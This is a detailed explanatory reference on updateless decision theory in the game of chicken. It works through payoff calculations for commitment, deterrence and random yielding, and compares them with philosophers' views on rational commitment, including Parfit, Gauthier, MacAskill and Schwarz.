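A rewrite that the opponent can't detect won't make the opponent swerve. If the opponent is going straight because it expects the agent to swerve, an undetected rewrite increases the agent's loss from 1 to 10. In the copied-code game, by contrast, the opponent couldn't see the rewrite but could predict it from the original program.

Rewriting also fails against an opponent that sees the new program but doesn't react, such as an immovable driver, and against one that has already thrown out its own steering wheel. The table compares the payoffs when the agent has the option of becoming immovable:

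| Opponent | Best payoff without rewriting | Payoff after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the agent's move correctly, whatever its program | +1 | +1 |
| Understands only the new program, and otherwise expects a swerve | −1 | +1 |
| Can't detect or predict the rewrite, and expects a swerve | −1 | −10 |
| Goes straight whatever it sees | −1 | −10 |
| Has already thrown out its steering wheel | −1 | −10 |

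An agent that rewrites itself to never swerve before it knows which opponent it will meet also loses the ability to respond to what it sees. If one opponent in ten is recognizably immovable and the rest are perfect best responders, this lowers its average payoff from +0.8 to −0.1. It could instead rewrite itself to swerve only when it recognizes an immovable opponent, but UDT already does exactly that against this mix of opponents.

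The last row of the table treats the opponent's commitment as fixed. But the opponent might have thrown out its steering wheel only because it expected the UDT driver to swerve. In that case, the driver's policy could have affected the opponent's decision.

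## Should UDT crash into an opponent that made itself unable to swerve?

UDT swerves for a driver whose steering has failed, because its policy can't affect whether the steering works. But another driver may have removed the steering wheel because UDT swerves for cars that can't turn. In the comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, the commenter who later proposed the lower-bound formula argued that UDT should crash into the second driver.

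### The argument for crashing

The argument has five steps:

1. UDT swerves for a driver who would go straight whatever UDT's policy was.
2. A clever opponent who knows this can make itself immovable and expect UDT to swerve.
3. The opponent does this because of what it expects from UDT, so UDT's policy affects the opponent's earlier reasoning as well as the result on the road.
4. If UDT's policy were to crash into such opponents, a clever opponent would foresee the crash and keep its steering wheel.
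5. UDT should therefore adopt that policy, and will rarely have to carry it out.

The commenter says UDT can "retroactively erase the situation" by crashing. The crash doesn't change the past, but the opponent works out how UDT would respond to a car without a steering wheel before deciding whether to remove its own. If UDT would go straight, the opponent keeps its wheel, so UDT never faces a car that can't swerve.

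An opponent that keeps its steering wheel faces a UDT driver who goes straight, so it swerves and gets −1. If it removes the wheel, it gets +1 when UDT swerves, which is 2 points better than keeping the wheel, and −10 when UDT crashes into it, which is 9 points worse.

An agent with a prior can compare a policy of yielding to immovable opponents with a policy of refusing, and which one does better depends on how many of those opponents would have been immovable whatever the agent's policy. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues instead that neither policy can be right, using the example of an immovable program called HawkBot. If you yield to HawkBot, opponents that predict this will turn themselves into HawkBots. If you refuse, you are more or less a HawkBot yourself, and two HawkBots crash.

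### Why the argument may need logical updatelessness

Another commenter replies that crashing as a deterrent requires logical updatelessness, which UDT doesn't have and nobody knows how to achieve in general.

This matters only if UDT learns by calculation that the opponent can't swerve, as it did with the human it simulated. If it instead sees through the windscreen that the wheel is gone, UDT 1.1 can choose to crash, as long as its prior lets the opponent's decision to remove the wheel depend on UDT's policy.

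If UDT reads the opponent's code before choosing a policy and proves that the opponent goes straight, it swerves. The lower-bound formula also swerves. As the second commenter points out, it is hard to see how that version of UDT could erase anything by crashing.

To be logically updateless about an opponent, an agent would have to decide how to respond to such a proof before looking for one. It would need probabilities for the results of calculations it hadn't done, and an account of how those results would differ if its policy were different. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists both as unsolved. An agent never observes what its untaken actions would have led to, and there is no working form of updatelessness for computations. The post describes these obstacles for agents that use logical induction but argues that they are more general.

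*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* examines whether solving the first problem would also solve the second. It offers a partial substitute for updatelessness, which assumes we already have trustworthy axioms about what an agent would have gained by following a different strategy. In chicken, those axioms would have to settle whether this opponent would have kept its steering wheel if UDT's policy had been to crash. That is the main thing UDT needs to know, so the approach leaves much of the difficulty unresolved.

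Being updateless about observations is easier than being updateless about calculations because an agent can, in principle, list every possible observation in advance and choose a response to each. For calculations, the early agent has to write instructions for a later self that knows more mathematics than it does. Demski's ideal is for early beliefs to allow for everything that later calculations might show, but he says nobody has found such beliefs. Dai, who proposed UDT, also says in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that it isn't clear how to make the most obvious version of logical updatelessness work.

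*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that an agent would not avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on all the facts. The opponent could exploit that decision in the same way.

A commenter on that post would rather accept the limitation. They suggest ignoring observations when choosing a policy but always using the results of calculations, so that an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. This agent could crash into a driver it saw without a steering wheel, but would yield to one whose code it had read before choosing. An opponent trying to beat it would do better to publish its source code than to throw out its wheel. The post's author objects that other agents may exploit it this way, and the commenter is willing to lose some value as a result.

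### When crashing is the better policy

The calculations here are this reference's own, because nobody in the thread puts numbers on the argument. They assume that UDT can compare its policies from the prior, either because it learns about the opponent by observation or because someone has solved the problem of logical updatelessness.

Suppose a share m of opponents are unable to swerve by nature, like a driver with broken steering. A share s make themselves unable to swerve only if they benefit from it. The rest always play their best response. UDT can see whether an opponent can swerve, but not why it can't. It goes straight against any opponent that can swerve.

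If UDT yields to every immovable driver, the strategic drivers all remove their wheels. UDT gets −1 from a share m + s of its games and +1 from the rest, which averages

1 − 2m − 2s.

If UDT crashes into every immovable driver, the strategic drivers keep their wheels and swerve. UDT gets −10 from the share m and +1 from everyone else, which averages

1 − 11m.

UDT loses 9 points for each naturally immovable driver (m) it crashes into instead of swerving, and gains 2 for each strategic driver (s) it deters. Crashing is therefore better when 9m < 2s.

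The table compares the policies for two mixes of opponents. In both, 18 percent of opponents are strategic, so crashing is better only if fewer than 4 percent are immovable by nature.

| UDT's policy toward immovable drivers | Average payoff | m = 2%, s = 18% | m = 10%, s = 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield to all of them | 1 − 2m − 2s | +0.60 | +0.44 |
| Crash into all of them | 1 − 11m | +0.78 | −0.10 |
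| Yield only to those immovable by nature | 1 − 2m | +0.96 | +0.80 |

The last policy requires UDT to tell the two kinds of driver apart. Strategic drivers then gain nothing by removing their wheels, and UDT never has to crash into anyone. This policy beats the other two whenever both kinds of driver exist.

UDT can't easily learn s from experience. If it crashes into every immovable driver and this deters the strategic ones, then every immovable driver it meets is immovable by nature. It will see only pointless crashes, whether there were many strategic drivers to deter or none. It must get its estimate of s from its prior, or from games played by drivers who yield.

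### When deterrence fails

The figure of 1 − 11m assumes that deterrence works perfectly, meaning that every strategic driver finds out UDT's policy, believes it, and therefore keeps its steering wheel.

Suppose instead that a fraction e of strategic drivers remove their wheels anyway, perhaps because they misread the policy. UDT crashes into them too, so its average falls to 1 − 11m − 11es. Crashing is now better than yielding only if

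m < s(2 − 11e)/9.

Suppose 2 percent of opponents are immovable by nature and 18 percent are strategic. Crashing is then not worthwhile if more than one in eleven strategic drivers is undeterred. If more than two in eleven are undeterred, crashing is the worse policy even when no opponent is immovable by nature.

An opponent might also decide without considering UDT's policy, in which case the policy can't deter it. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a LessWrong post about logical decision theories (a family that includes UDT and FDT), says that the target and the threatener at first glance have symmetric problems, since each wants a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, so that the other has to adapt to it. In the calculation above, a driver who removes the wheel without considering UDT's response counts towards m, even if the driver is clever and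 the steering worked beforehand.

The same commenter thinks some ways of breaking the symmetry may favor the targets, such as cooperation between them, while others may favor the threateners. The calculation doesn't show which side has the advantage, because m and s are inputs to it.

### Telling a broken wheel from a discarded one

*How to give in to threats* tries to separate the two cases by their causes. In the comments, its author says that agents using these theories may swerve for a boulder that natural forces sent rolling toward them, but not for one that somebody created to influence their response. They also pay rent, because a landlord who evicts a non-paying tenant does so to let the property to someone else, and would want to do this even if it had no effect on whether tenants paid.

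Whether UDT should swerve for Schelling's insured driver depends on why the driver bought full insurance. If they bought it for ordinary reasons, they go straight because a crash costs them nothing, and UDT should swerve. If they bought it only to make others yield, UDT has the same reason to refuse to swerve as it has with a driver who threw out the steering wheel.

One commenter objects that agents would then have an incentive to look like part of nature. Another replies that an agent that becomes a rock for one game and collects the winnings afterwards is still an agent, as is anyone who sends a rock in their place. A third compares this to companies that give their customer service staff no authority to negotiate. These replies explain whom UDT would want to deter, but they don't help a driver who can't tell whether an agent is behind the rock.

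But disguise works only while few drivers use it. By the earlier threshold, UDT yields to unexplained immovable drivers while there are fewer than 4.5 strategic ones for each natural one. If 2 percent of opponents are immovable by nature, up to 9 percent can imitate them successfully. If more try, UDT does better to crash into all unexplained immovable drivers than to yield to them all.

Even an unreliable inspection can help. Suppose UDT correctly identifies 90 percent of each kind of immovable driver, strategic and natural, and crashes only into those it judges strategic. A strategic driver who removed the wheel would then average 0.1 − 9 = −8.9, so none of them do it. UDT mistakenly hits one naturally immovable driver in ten and averages 1 − 2.9m overall. With m at 10 percent, that is +0.71, which is close to what it would get with perfect information.

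The author also says it doesn't matter whether someone who turns into a boulder was trying to predict these agents in particular, as long as they expected some agents to swerve. This is harder to defend when UDT drivers are rare. Suppose an opponent must decide whether to remove its wheel before it knows whom it will meet. If it removes the wheel, a share u of drivers would crash into it and the rest would yield. If it keeps the wheel, all of them would go straight. Removing the wheel earns it 1 − 11u on average, which is better than the −1 it gets by keeping the wheel and swerving if u is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. Below that level, UDT's policy doesn't affect the opponent's decision, so crashing loses UDT 9 points and deters nobody. The author says these agents swerve when yielding doesn't lead more opponents to become boulders, so they should swerve here.

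### Yielding just often enough

UDT can yield at random instead of always yielding or always crashing. *How to give in to threats* proposes doing this with a probability just low enough that the opponent doesn't gain, on average, by making the threat.

The idea comes from Yudkowsky's treatment of the ultimatum game. Suppose two players divide $10 and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer an equal split. But the responder still accepts most of the time, so an honest disagreement about fairness usually doesn't leave both players with nothing.

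In the main chicken table, we can take mutual swerving as the fair outcome, worth 0 to each driver. Suppose an opponent has made itself immovable and UDT swerves with probability y. The opponent's expected payoff is

y − 10(1 − y) = 11y − 10,

which is below 0 when y is below 10/11. UDT should therefore swerve slightly less than ten times in eleven. Against a driver who goes straight anyway, this gives UDT an average of about −1.8, compared with −1 for always swerving and −10 for always crashing.

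The post's own example uses different payoffs: 5 for winning, −1 for backing down, −100 for a crash, and 0 if both swerve. The post takes the fair value to be 2, which each driver can get on average by letting a fair coin decide who swerves. If the opponent commits to going straight, the UDT driver yields with probability 97 percent. The opponent then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the 2 it would have averaged with the coin toss. Committing is worse for the opponent than the coin toss whenever the UDT driver yields with probability below 102/105, or about 97.1 percent.

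A UDT driver that swerves 97 percent of the time against a committed opponent averages −3.97. The post emphasizes how much better this is than never swerving, which would lose 100 every time, but the loss is still almost four times that from always swerving. The driver accepts the extra loss to make committing unattractive to the opponent.

A worse crash hardly increases UDT's average loss against a committed opponent. In the main table, if the crash payoff is −c, UDT can yield with a probability just below c/(c + 1). Its average payoff against a committed opponent is then about −2c/(c + 1), which never falls below −2 however large c is. With a crash payoff of −1,000, UDT goes straight only about once in 1,001 games.

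The limit of 10/11 applies only if the opponent could otherwise have had a draw. A UDT driver who goes straight against every opponent that can swerve leaves them with −1, so they have more to gain by making themselves unable to swerve. To deter them, UDT must keep their expected payoff from doing so below −1, which means yielding slightly less than 9/11 of the time. UDT's average against naturally immovable drivers then falls to about −2.6.

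We can add this policy to the earlier comparison. If UDT goes straight against everyone who can swerve, and yields to immovable drivers just under 9/11 of the time, its average approaches

1 − (40/11)m, or about 1 − 3.6m.

With 18 percent of opponents strategic, this is about +0.93 when 2 percent are immovable by nature and +0.64 when 10 percent are. In both cases it beats always yielding and always crashing. It beats always yielding whenever m, the share of opponents immovable by nature, is below 11s/9, where s is the strategic share. Crashing with certainty beats always yielding only when m is below 2s/9.

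If UDT can't tell strategic immovable drivers from the others, then in this model it should either always yield or yield just under 9/11 of the time, depending on its prior. If it yields often enough for strategic drivers to gain by making themselves unable to swerve, they will do so, and UDT does best by always yielding. If it yields rarely enough to deter them, crashing more often only lowers its score.

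### What random yielding depends on

The two drivers have to agree, at least roughly, on what is fair. In the post's example, the opponent sincerely believes it deserves to win two times in three. It proposes a weighted coin, which would give it an average of 3 and UDT an average of 1, and will go straight if UDT refuses. UDT still thinks 2 is fair, so it agrees with a probability just below 102/103, and they crash in the remaining cases. UDT then averages only about 0.02, compared with the 1 it would have averaged by always accepting the coin.

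A commenter asks whether an agent should revise its idea of fairness if others often reject it. If it does, opponents may be able to exploit it by rejecting fair offers. If it doesn't, the commenter thinks the losses in complicated situations could be almost as bad as those from never giving in. The post would allow revision among children who are still learning what is fair, but probably not between adults and aliens, and certainly not toward an unequal split. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* doubts that sticking to one's own idea of fairness will persuade the other side, which might decide to punish ideas of fairness too far from its own.

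A UDT driver must also know what the opponent stands to gain. If winning is worth 3 to the opponent instead of 1, with a draw still worth 0, the limit falls from 10/11 to 10/13, or about 77 percent. If the UDT driver still yielded 90 percent of the time, the opponent would gain an average of 1.7 by making the threat. The post advises not giving in at all when the opponent's payoffs are completely unknown. A commenter points out that this would mean refusing to swerve for a boulder. The author replies that UDT would swerve for a natural boulder and probably wouldn't regard it as a threat.

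The opponent, in turn, must be able to predict UDT's policy before committing. It could read the probability from UDT's code, but a driver's record is less informative. If UDT yields ten times in eleven, there is still a 39 percent chance that it will yield in ten straight games, and an opponent that sees only those games may conclude that it always yields. If UDT yields 97 percent of the time, as in the post's example, that chance is 74 percent. A commenter asks how anyone could announce such a policy without being accused of gambling with lives. The author suggests that public statistics on past decisions might replace an announcement.

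A threat that the opponent can withdraw is harder to deter. Suppose the opponent throws out its steering wheel but keeps a spare under the seat, and swerves if it sees UDT going straight. If UDT yields 10/11 of the time, the opponent wins ten games in eleven and backs down in the other, for an average of about +0.8. It never crashes, so it has no reason to stop making threats. A commenter finds the same weakness in the ultimatum game. If the responder accepts a $9 demand half the time, the proposer can open with that demand and offer an equal split after a refusal, for an average of $7. The author suggests rejecting every early offer and randomizing only over the last one. In chicken, UDT would have to wait to randomize until the opponent no longer had time to fit the spare.

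Another commenter asks for a formal version of the theory from which these results would follow, and someone replies that they recall Yudkowsky describing this as an open problem. The calculations above show that a UDT driver with a suitable prior would choose random yielding, assuming the strategic drivers' decisions depend on UDT's policy in the right way, but they don't provide such a theory.

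Some crashes still happen even if all of this works. If 10 percent of opponents are immovable by nature, a UDT driver who yields 9/11 of the time crashes in about 1.8 percent of its games, compared with 10 percent if it never yields. If deterrence is perfect, all of those crashes are with drivers who could not have swerved no matter what UDT's policy was.

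## Is it rational to carry out a commitment that leads to a crash?

Suppose a UDT driver can still swerve for a moment after the other driver's last chance to do so has passed, and it sees that the other car hasn't turned. Swerving now has a payoff of −1, and going straight has a payoff of −10. UDT may still go straight, even though a crash can't deter anyone, since the driver will never play again and nobody else will learn what it did.

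### When UDT goes straight anyway

This reference's own calculation leaves random choices aside and compares two policies. A driver who holds goes straight whatever it sees, and a driver who flinches swerves if the other car hasn't turned. A best responder turns if it predicts a hold and goes straight if it predicts a flinch. If some opponents are immovable and the rest are perfect best responders, the average payoffs are the same as when the driver sees nothing before it moves, so holding is again better when fewer than 2/11 of opponents are immovable.

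If 10 percent of opponents never turn, always going straight has an average payoff of −0.1, while turning whenever the other car hasn't turned averages −1. UDT's policy is therefore to go straight even when it sees that the other car hasn't turned. Any opponent that best responds to this policy would have turned by then, so the driver knows that its opponent will never turn and that they are about to crash.

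UDT swerves if more than 2/11 of opponents would go straight whatever its policy. It also swerves if it can recognize that its current opponent is one of them, such as a driver with broken steering. UDT 1.1 also swerves if it proves, before choosing a policy, that the opponent won't turn, as it did for the human it simulated.

A driver that can randomize does better by swerving just under 9/11 of the time when the other car doesn't turn, as it did to deter drivers from removing their steering wheels. But it still goes straight the rest of the time, and we can still ask whether that is rational when it leads to a crash.

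### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Philosophers argued about this in the 1980s, over nuclear deterrence. A threat to retaliate may prevent an attack, but if the attack comes anyway, retaliating may achieve nothing. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) describes two camps. Gregory Kavka and David Lewis treated making the threat and carrying it out as logically independent questions. Dworkin and David Gauthier held that if the threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. In *Devil's Bargains*, a reply to Gauthier, Lewis notes that the paradox disappears if retaliation would serve some genuine end. The driver in our example has no later games and no audience so that crashing can't serve such an end.

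Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) describes a case close to chicken. Two people who can't hide their intentions live on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, and the other's only protection is to become someone who ignores threats. This works until the first person, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but would be irrational to ignore this one. By the same reasoning, it can be rational to become a driver who goes straight, but irrational to keep going straight once the other car has failed to turn.

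Parfit argues that the benefits come from having the disposition, and that the acts are merely "unwelcome side-effects". This is his answer to the objection that the disposition is useful only because the agent would act on it. He adapts a case of Schelling's in which a robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his own manuscripts, which doesn't deter the robber. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to take the drug, even though it made him irrationally burn his manuscripts.

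The crash resembles the burning in that it does nothing to make any best responder turn. But the drug would protect the man even if he burned nothing, whereas an accurate predictor gives way only to drivers who really would hold. A driver who intends to hold but would lose its nerve at the last moment counts as one who flinches. Parfit could accept this and still call the crash irrational, because he says that being unable to overcome a disposition may excuse an act but doesn't make it rational.

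William MacAskill draws the same distinction in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He suggests using causal decision theory to evaluate acts, characters and rules separately. Swerving may then be the right act even if the best kind of driver to be is one who stays on course. He sees no contradiction, because the act and the disposition are different.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and has no chance of facing a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane", since the person is already being blackmailed and refusing can't prevent that.

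He also suggests making an agent resist blackmail by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay. In our table, a CDT driver would go straight at a car that hasn't turned if pride raised its payoff from crashing by more than 9 points. Best responders who knew this would turn, just as they would for Schelling's insured driver. But unless its pride were selective, this driver would also crash into people with broken steering.

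### Which objections to FDT apply to UDT

MacAskill's main example is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would not have put a bomb there. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent is the last person in the universe. FDT recommends taking Left. MacAskill says this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the basic principle that an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff.

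This objection fully applies to UDT. In Bomb, UDT takes Left as long as burning to death is less than a trillion trillion times as bad as paying $100. In chicken, the UDT driver knows it will get −1 by swerving and −10 by holding, and it holds. The chicken case is also less far-fetched, because it depends on one opponent in ten being immovable rather than on a nearly impossible mistake.

A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that Bomb doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, UDT can take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, and the conflict disappears. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. An agent that cares only about itself would then take Right, because a choice made in the simulation does it no harm. The commenter says UDT can't express this kind of selfishness,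 because its utility function covers whole histories of the world without identifying which person in them is the agent.

Another commenter replies that even a selfish agent would have wanted to commit to Left before opening its eyes. The first commenter agrees, but doesn't know how to answer an agent who says it made no such commitment and so may take Right.

Following Guaranteed Payoffs can also leave someone worse off. Suppose a motorist finds someone dying in the desert and will drive them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him on arrival. Once in town, the passenger is certain to gain nothing by paying, so the principle implies that they shouldn't pay, and a motorist who foresees this leaves them in the desert. Many people think the passenger should pay. Someone can reject Guaranteed Payoffs for this reason and still think the driver in chicken should swerve, because a passenger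 who pays is better off than if they had never been willing to pay, while a driver who crashes is worse off than if it had never been willing to crash.

MacAskill's other objections apply less well to UDT. He argues that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, which would make FDT's recommendations indeterminate. In the comments, Demski replies that UDT is well defined for a single-player game that sets out every observation, choice and outcome. The calculation at the start of this section stipulated how opponents respond to each policy, so it didn't require identifying any algorithms. The difficulty returns when UDT has to work out those responses itself.

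MacAskill also finds the claim that FDT "gets the most utility" unclear. Demski says that for UDT it means having the highest expected utility by the agent's own prior. MacAskill thinks this makes the prior too important. If an agent's prior was that it preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, and it has since learned that it prefers hummus, it should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that a UDT agent would choose hummus, because "eat whichever I turn out to like" is the best policy by the prior. A UDT agent goes against what it has learned only if doing so improves its results in other possible cases, as holding does in chicken.

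### Gauthier's defense of commitment, and its limit

Gauthier is the best-known defender of acting on a commitment when doing so no longer benefits the agent. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts with two farmers. One needs help with his harvest next week, and the other needs help a week later. The first is about to retire to Florida, so once he has been helped, he has nothing to gain by helping in return. If he decides each act by its consequences, his neighbor will foresee that he won't return the help and will refuse to help him, so he will have to harvest alone.

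Gauthier concludes that the farmer is deliberating in the wrong way. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible. On this view, an act is rational if such deliberation supports it. Being someone who returns help lets the farmer give a sincere assurance, so returning the help is rational.

Gauthier applies this to Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay you $1 million tonight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. He is good at detecting insincerity, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. Kavka thought drinking couldn't be rational. Gauthier replies that it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning, if this convinced the scholar. Deciding to drink, and then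 drinking, gets you the same money without the miserable night.

Gauthier's defense of keeping commitments doesn't cover the UDT driver, because he holds that a rational agent can't commit itself to an act if it believes that performing the act would leave it worse off than if it had made no commitment. The toxin drinker meets this condition, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness, but the driver doesn't, because the crash gives it −10 and it would have got −1 without the commitment.

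Gauthier had earlier gone further. Parfit sets out three versions of the view. Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if, when you acquired it, you reasonably expected to benefit. He later required that you still have reason to think that acquiring it made your life go better overall. Parfit offers a third version as a fallback, in which having the disposition must be making your life go better now.

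We can apply all three to the driver who holds. Compared with flinching, each win gains the driver 2 points and each crash loses it 9, so five wins outweigh one crash. The table assumes that one opponent in ten is immovable and that the driver expects no further games.

| View | Is crashing rational in the driver's only game? | Is it rational after five wins? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | No |
| Gauthier's early view | Yes | Yes |
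| Gauthier's revised view | No | Yes |
| Parfit's fallback version | No | No |
| UDT | Yes | Yes |

UDT matches Gauthier's early view, which he later gave up. His revised view is hard to defend in chicken because it makes the fifth win decisive, even though earlier wins don't affect what the driver can gain now. Parfit raises a similar objection, asking why he should keep ignoring threats "at the cost of death" merely because doing so once saved his life.

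### Paying for a way to bind oneself

Another defense is that CDT agents would themselves choose to commit. If one opponent in ten is immovable, a CDT driver that could bind itself to hold before anyone predicted its behavior would give up as much as 0.9 points to do so, because it would then average −0.1 instead of −1. Soares and Fallenstein take this kind of preference as a sign that CDT doesn't identify the best action. They add that an agent choosing among whole policies can always imitate one that acts on what it has learned, but not the other way round. UDT can still flinch, and does so whenever flinching has the higher expected score under its prior.

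Meacham asks when an agent using a decision rule would rank that rule among the best ways of deciding. He sets aside agents that expect their beliefs to become unreliable, their values to change or their resolve to fail, since they have other reasons to distrust their later choices. Even with these cases excluded, agents using CDT or EDT sometimes rank another rule higher. Under Meacham's alternative, committal decision theory, an agent performs the act that belongs to the best overall strategy, judged by the agent's initial probabilities. This is very close to UDT, and neither theory requires the agent to have actually made a commitment.

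Meacham thinks standard decision theory's failure to recommend itself counts against it but doesn't refute it. He admits that his own rule also has strange results. Under that rule, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should go there even if she expects to drink once she arrives, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

Parfit argues that wanting to be bound is no problem for the standard self-interest theory, which already recommends acquiring useful dispositions but holds that acting on them may be irrational. He also repeats Shelly Kagan's objection to an early argument of Gauthier's, in which the standard theory recommends believing Gauthier's theory instead. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because they conflict, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendation doesn't support Gauthier's. The same objection applies to anyone who infers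 that UDT is correct from the fact that CDT agents would pay to behave like UDT agents.

Gauthier replies that acts differ from beliefs. Beliefs have to match the facts, so a useful belief can still be false. He thinks there is no comparable standard for judging single acts apart from the agent's overall aim. If one way of deliberating defeats that aim and another doesn't, he sees no reason to call the self-defeating one rational. But he concedes that his opponents' position is consistent.

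### The disputed premise, and who ends up richer

Defenders and critics of UDT can agree on the payoffs, the probabilities and which kind of driver it is better to be. They disagree about whether it is rational to follow the best policy even when you know that doing so in your case will leave you worse off. Defenders say it is, and by "best" they mean best by the prior. Critics judge the act by what the agent knows when it acts.

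Many defenders appeal to results. This "why ain'cha rich?" argument was first used against CDT in Newcomb's problem, where agents who take one box usually end up richer than those who take both. The standard reply, which Meacham traces to Allan Gibbard and William Harper among others, is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent.

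He thinks a better reply is that the argument also counts against EDT, the theory it is usually used to support. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, EDT agents take both boxes and usually end up with $1,000. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees win nine games in ten against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. An EDT agent then always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more or loses less, and it expects to lose $7 over ten games. A CDT agent keeps betting on the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

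UDT does well in both cases. It takes one box and bets on the Yankees, the best policies to choose before seeing the boxes or hearing the predictor. So these examples don't rebut the argument when UDT's defenders use it.

In chicken, however, the result depends on which drivers we count. Suppose 1,000 drivers hold and 1,000 flinch, and each group meets 100 immovable opponents and 900 best responders.

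| | Drivers who hold | Drivers who flinch |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of all 1,000 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Number who see the other car stay on course | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average payoff of those drivers | −10 | −1 |

Drivers who hold do better overall, but among drivers facing a car that hasn't turned, those who flinch do better. Demski would count all the drivers. He says that a description of a decision problem should include how agents come to face it, and that agents should be judged by their results over that whole process. Schwarz would compare drivers who face the same choice, however they came to face it, though he admits he can't prove that his test is better. Choosing either comparison requires taking a side on the disputed premise, so showing which drivers do better can't settle it.

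A commenter on Schwarz's post defends FDT by arguing that the cases where it does worse are impossible, because a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never blackmails anyone who would refuse to pay. That defense doesn't work here, because the 100 drivers who crash really exist and nobody predicted them wrongly.

If we know what share of opponents is immovable, we can use the figures to decide what kind of driver to build. If 10 percent are immovable, an engineer choosing between these two policies should build a driver who holds. If 25 percent are, holding averages −1.75, and the engineer should build one who flinches. Critics of UDT can accept all of this. MacAskill adds that the best procedure for a real agent would probably be a set of rough rules unlike CDT, EDT or FDT, since nobody can do the calculations those theories require.

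### Keeping faith with a past self

The earlier proposal, to commit as soon as possible to whatever it would have been good to have committed to, could avoid the disputed premise. Its author suggests that it isn't a theory of rational choice. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would cover when to make our later selves choose irrationally. On this view, a driver can admit that swerving would be rational but still refuse to swerve, out of loyalty to the self who made the commitment.

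This makes the crash easier to understand, since people sometimes keep a promise that does them great harm, without thinking they gain by it. It also lets critics keep the word "irrational" without changing the recommended behavior. The author doesn't regard it as the final answer, and thinks a full justification would have to return to the metaphysical questions it tries to avoid. The author says that whether a person could keep such a commitment with their life at stake is an empirical question.

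The proposal fits a person who has actually made the commitment better than it fits UDT. A UDT driver follows the policy that is best by its prior, whether or not it considered that policy before the game. Meacham's theory raises the same issue, and he leaves open whether the initial probabilities are the first the agent ever had or those it ought to have had with no evidence. If they are the latter, the driver would be crashing out of loyalty to a past self who may never have existed.

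## What happens when both drivers are updateless?

A UDT driver beats a best responder because only the best responder adjusts to the other driver's policy. When two UDT drivers meet, neither adjusts, so the result depends on how much their programs and priors have in common. Calculations below without a citation are this report's own.

### Exact copies

Two cars that run the same deterministic UDT program are in the same position as UDT against the copier. If the program's prior takes this into account, both cars swerve and get 0.

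Randomizing doesn't help with the payoffs in the main table. If each copy independently goes straight with probability q, its wins and losses cancel out on average, leaving only the crashes. Its average payoff is therefore −10q², which is highest when q is 0.

Copies face a harder problem if winning gains one driver more than it costs the other. The earlier example in which a UDT driver yields 97 percent of the time had payoffs of this kind:

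| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +5 |
| **Go straight** | +5, −1 | −100, −100 |

Two copies that randomize independently now average

5q(1 − q) − q(1 − q) − 100q² = 4q − 104q².

This is highest, at about 0.04, when q = 1/52. The copies then go straight about 2 percent of the time and crash once in 2,704 games on average.

Two unrelated drivers would not settle on this policy, because a driver who always went straight against someone who goes straight only once in 52 games would average almost 3. In this table's mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 5/104 and averages about −0.05. The copies do slightly better because any change in one copy's policy is also a change in the other's, so neither tries to exploit the other's caution.

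### Copies that can tell themselves apart

Copies can do much better if each sees something different. Suppose one car, chosen at random, contains a card that reads "driver 1", and the other contains a card that reads "driver 2". The policy "go straight as driver 1 and swerve as driver 2" earns each driver 5 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 2. No policy does better, because the two drivers' payoffs never add up to more than 4.

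A coin toss that both drivers can see wouldn't be enough without the cards, because two copies that both see heads are still in identical situations and make the same move. The cards also have to be easy to read. If each driver independently misreads its card with probability ε, the average is 2 − 104ε(1 − ε), which drops below 0 when drivers misread about one card in 50.

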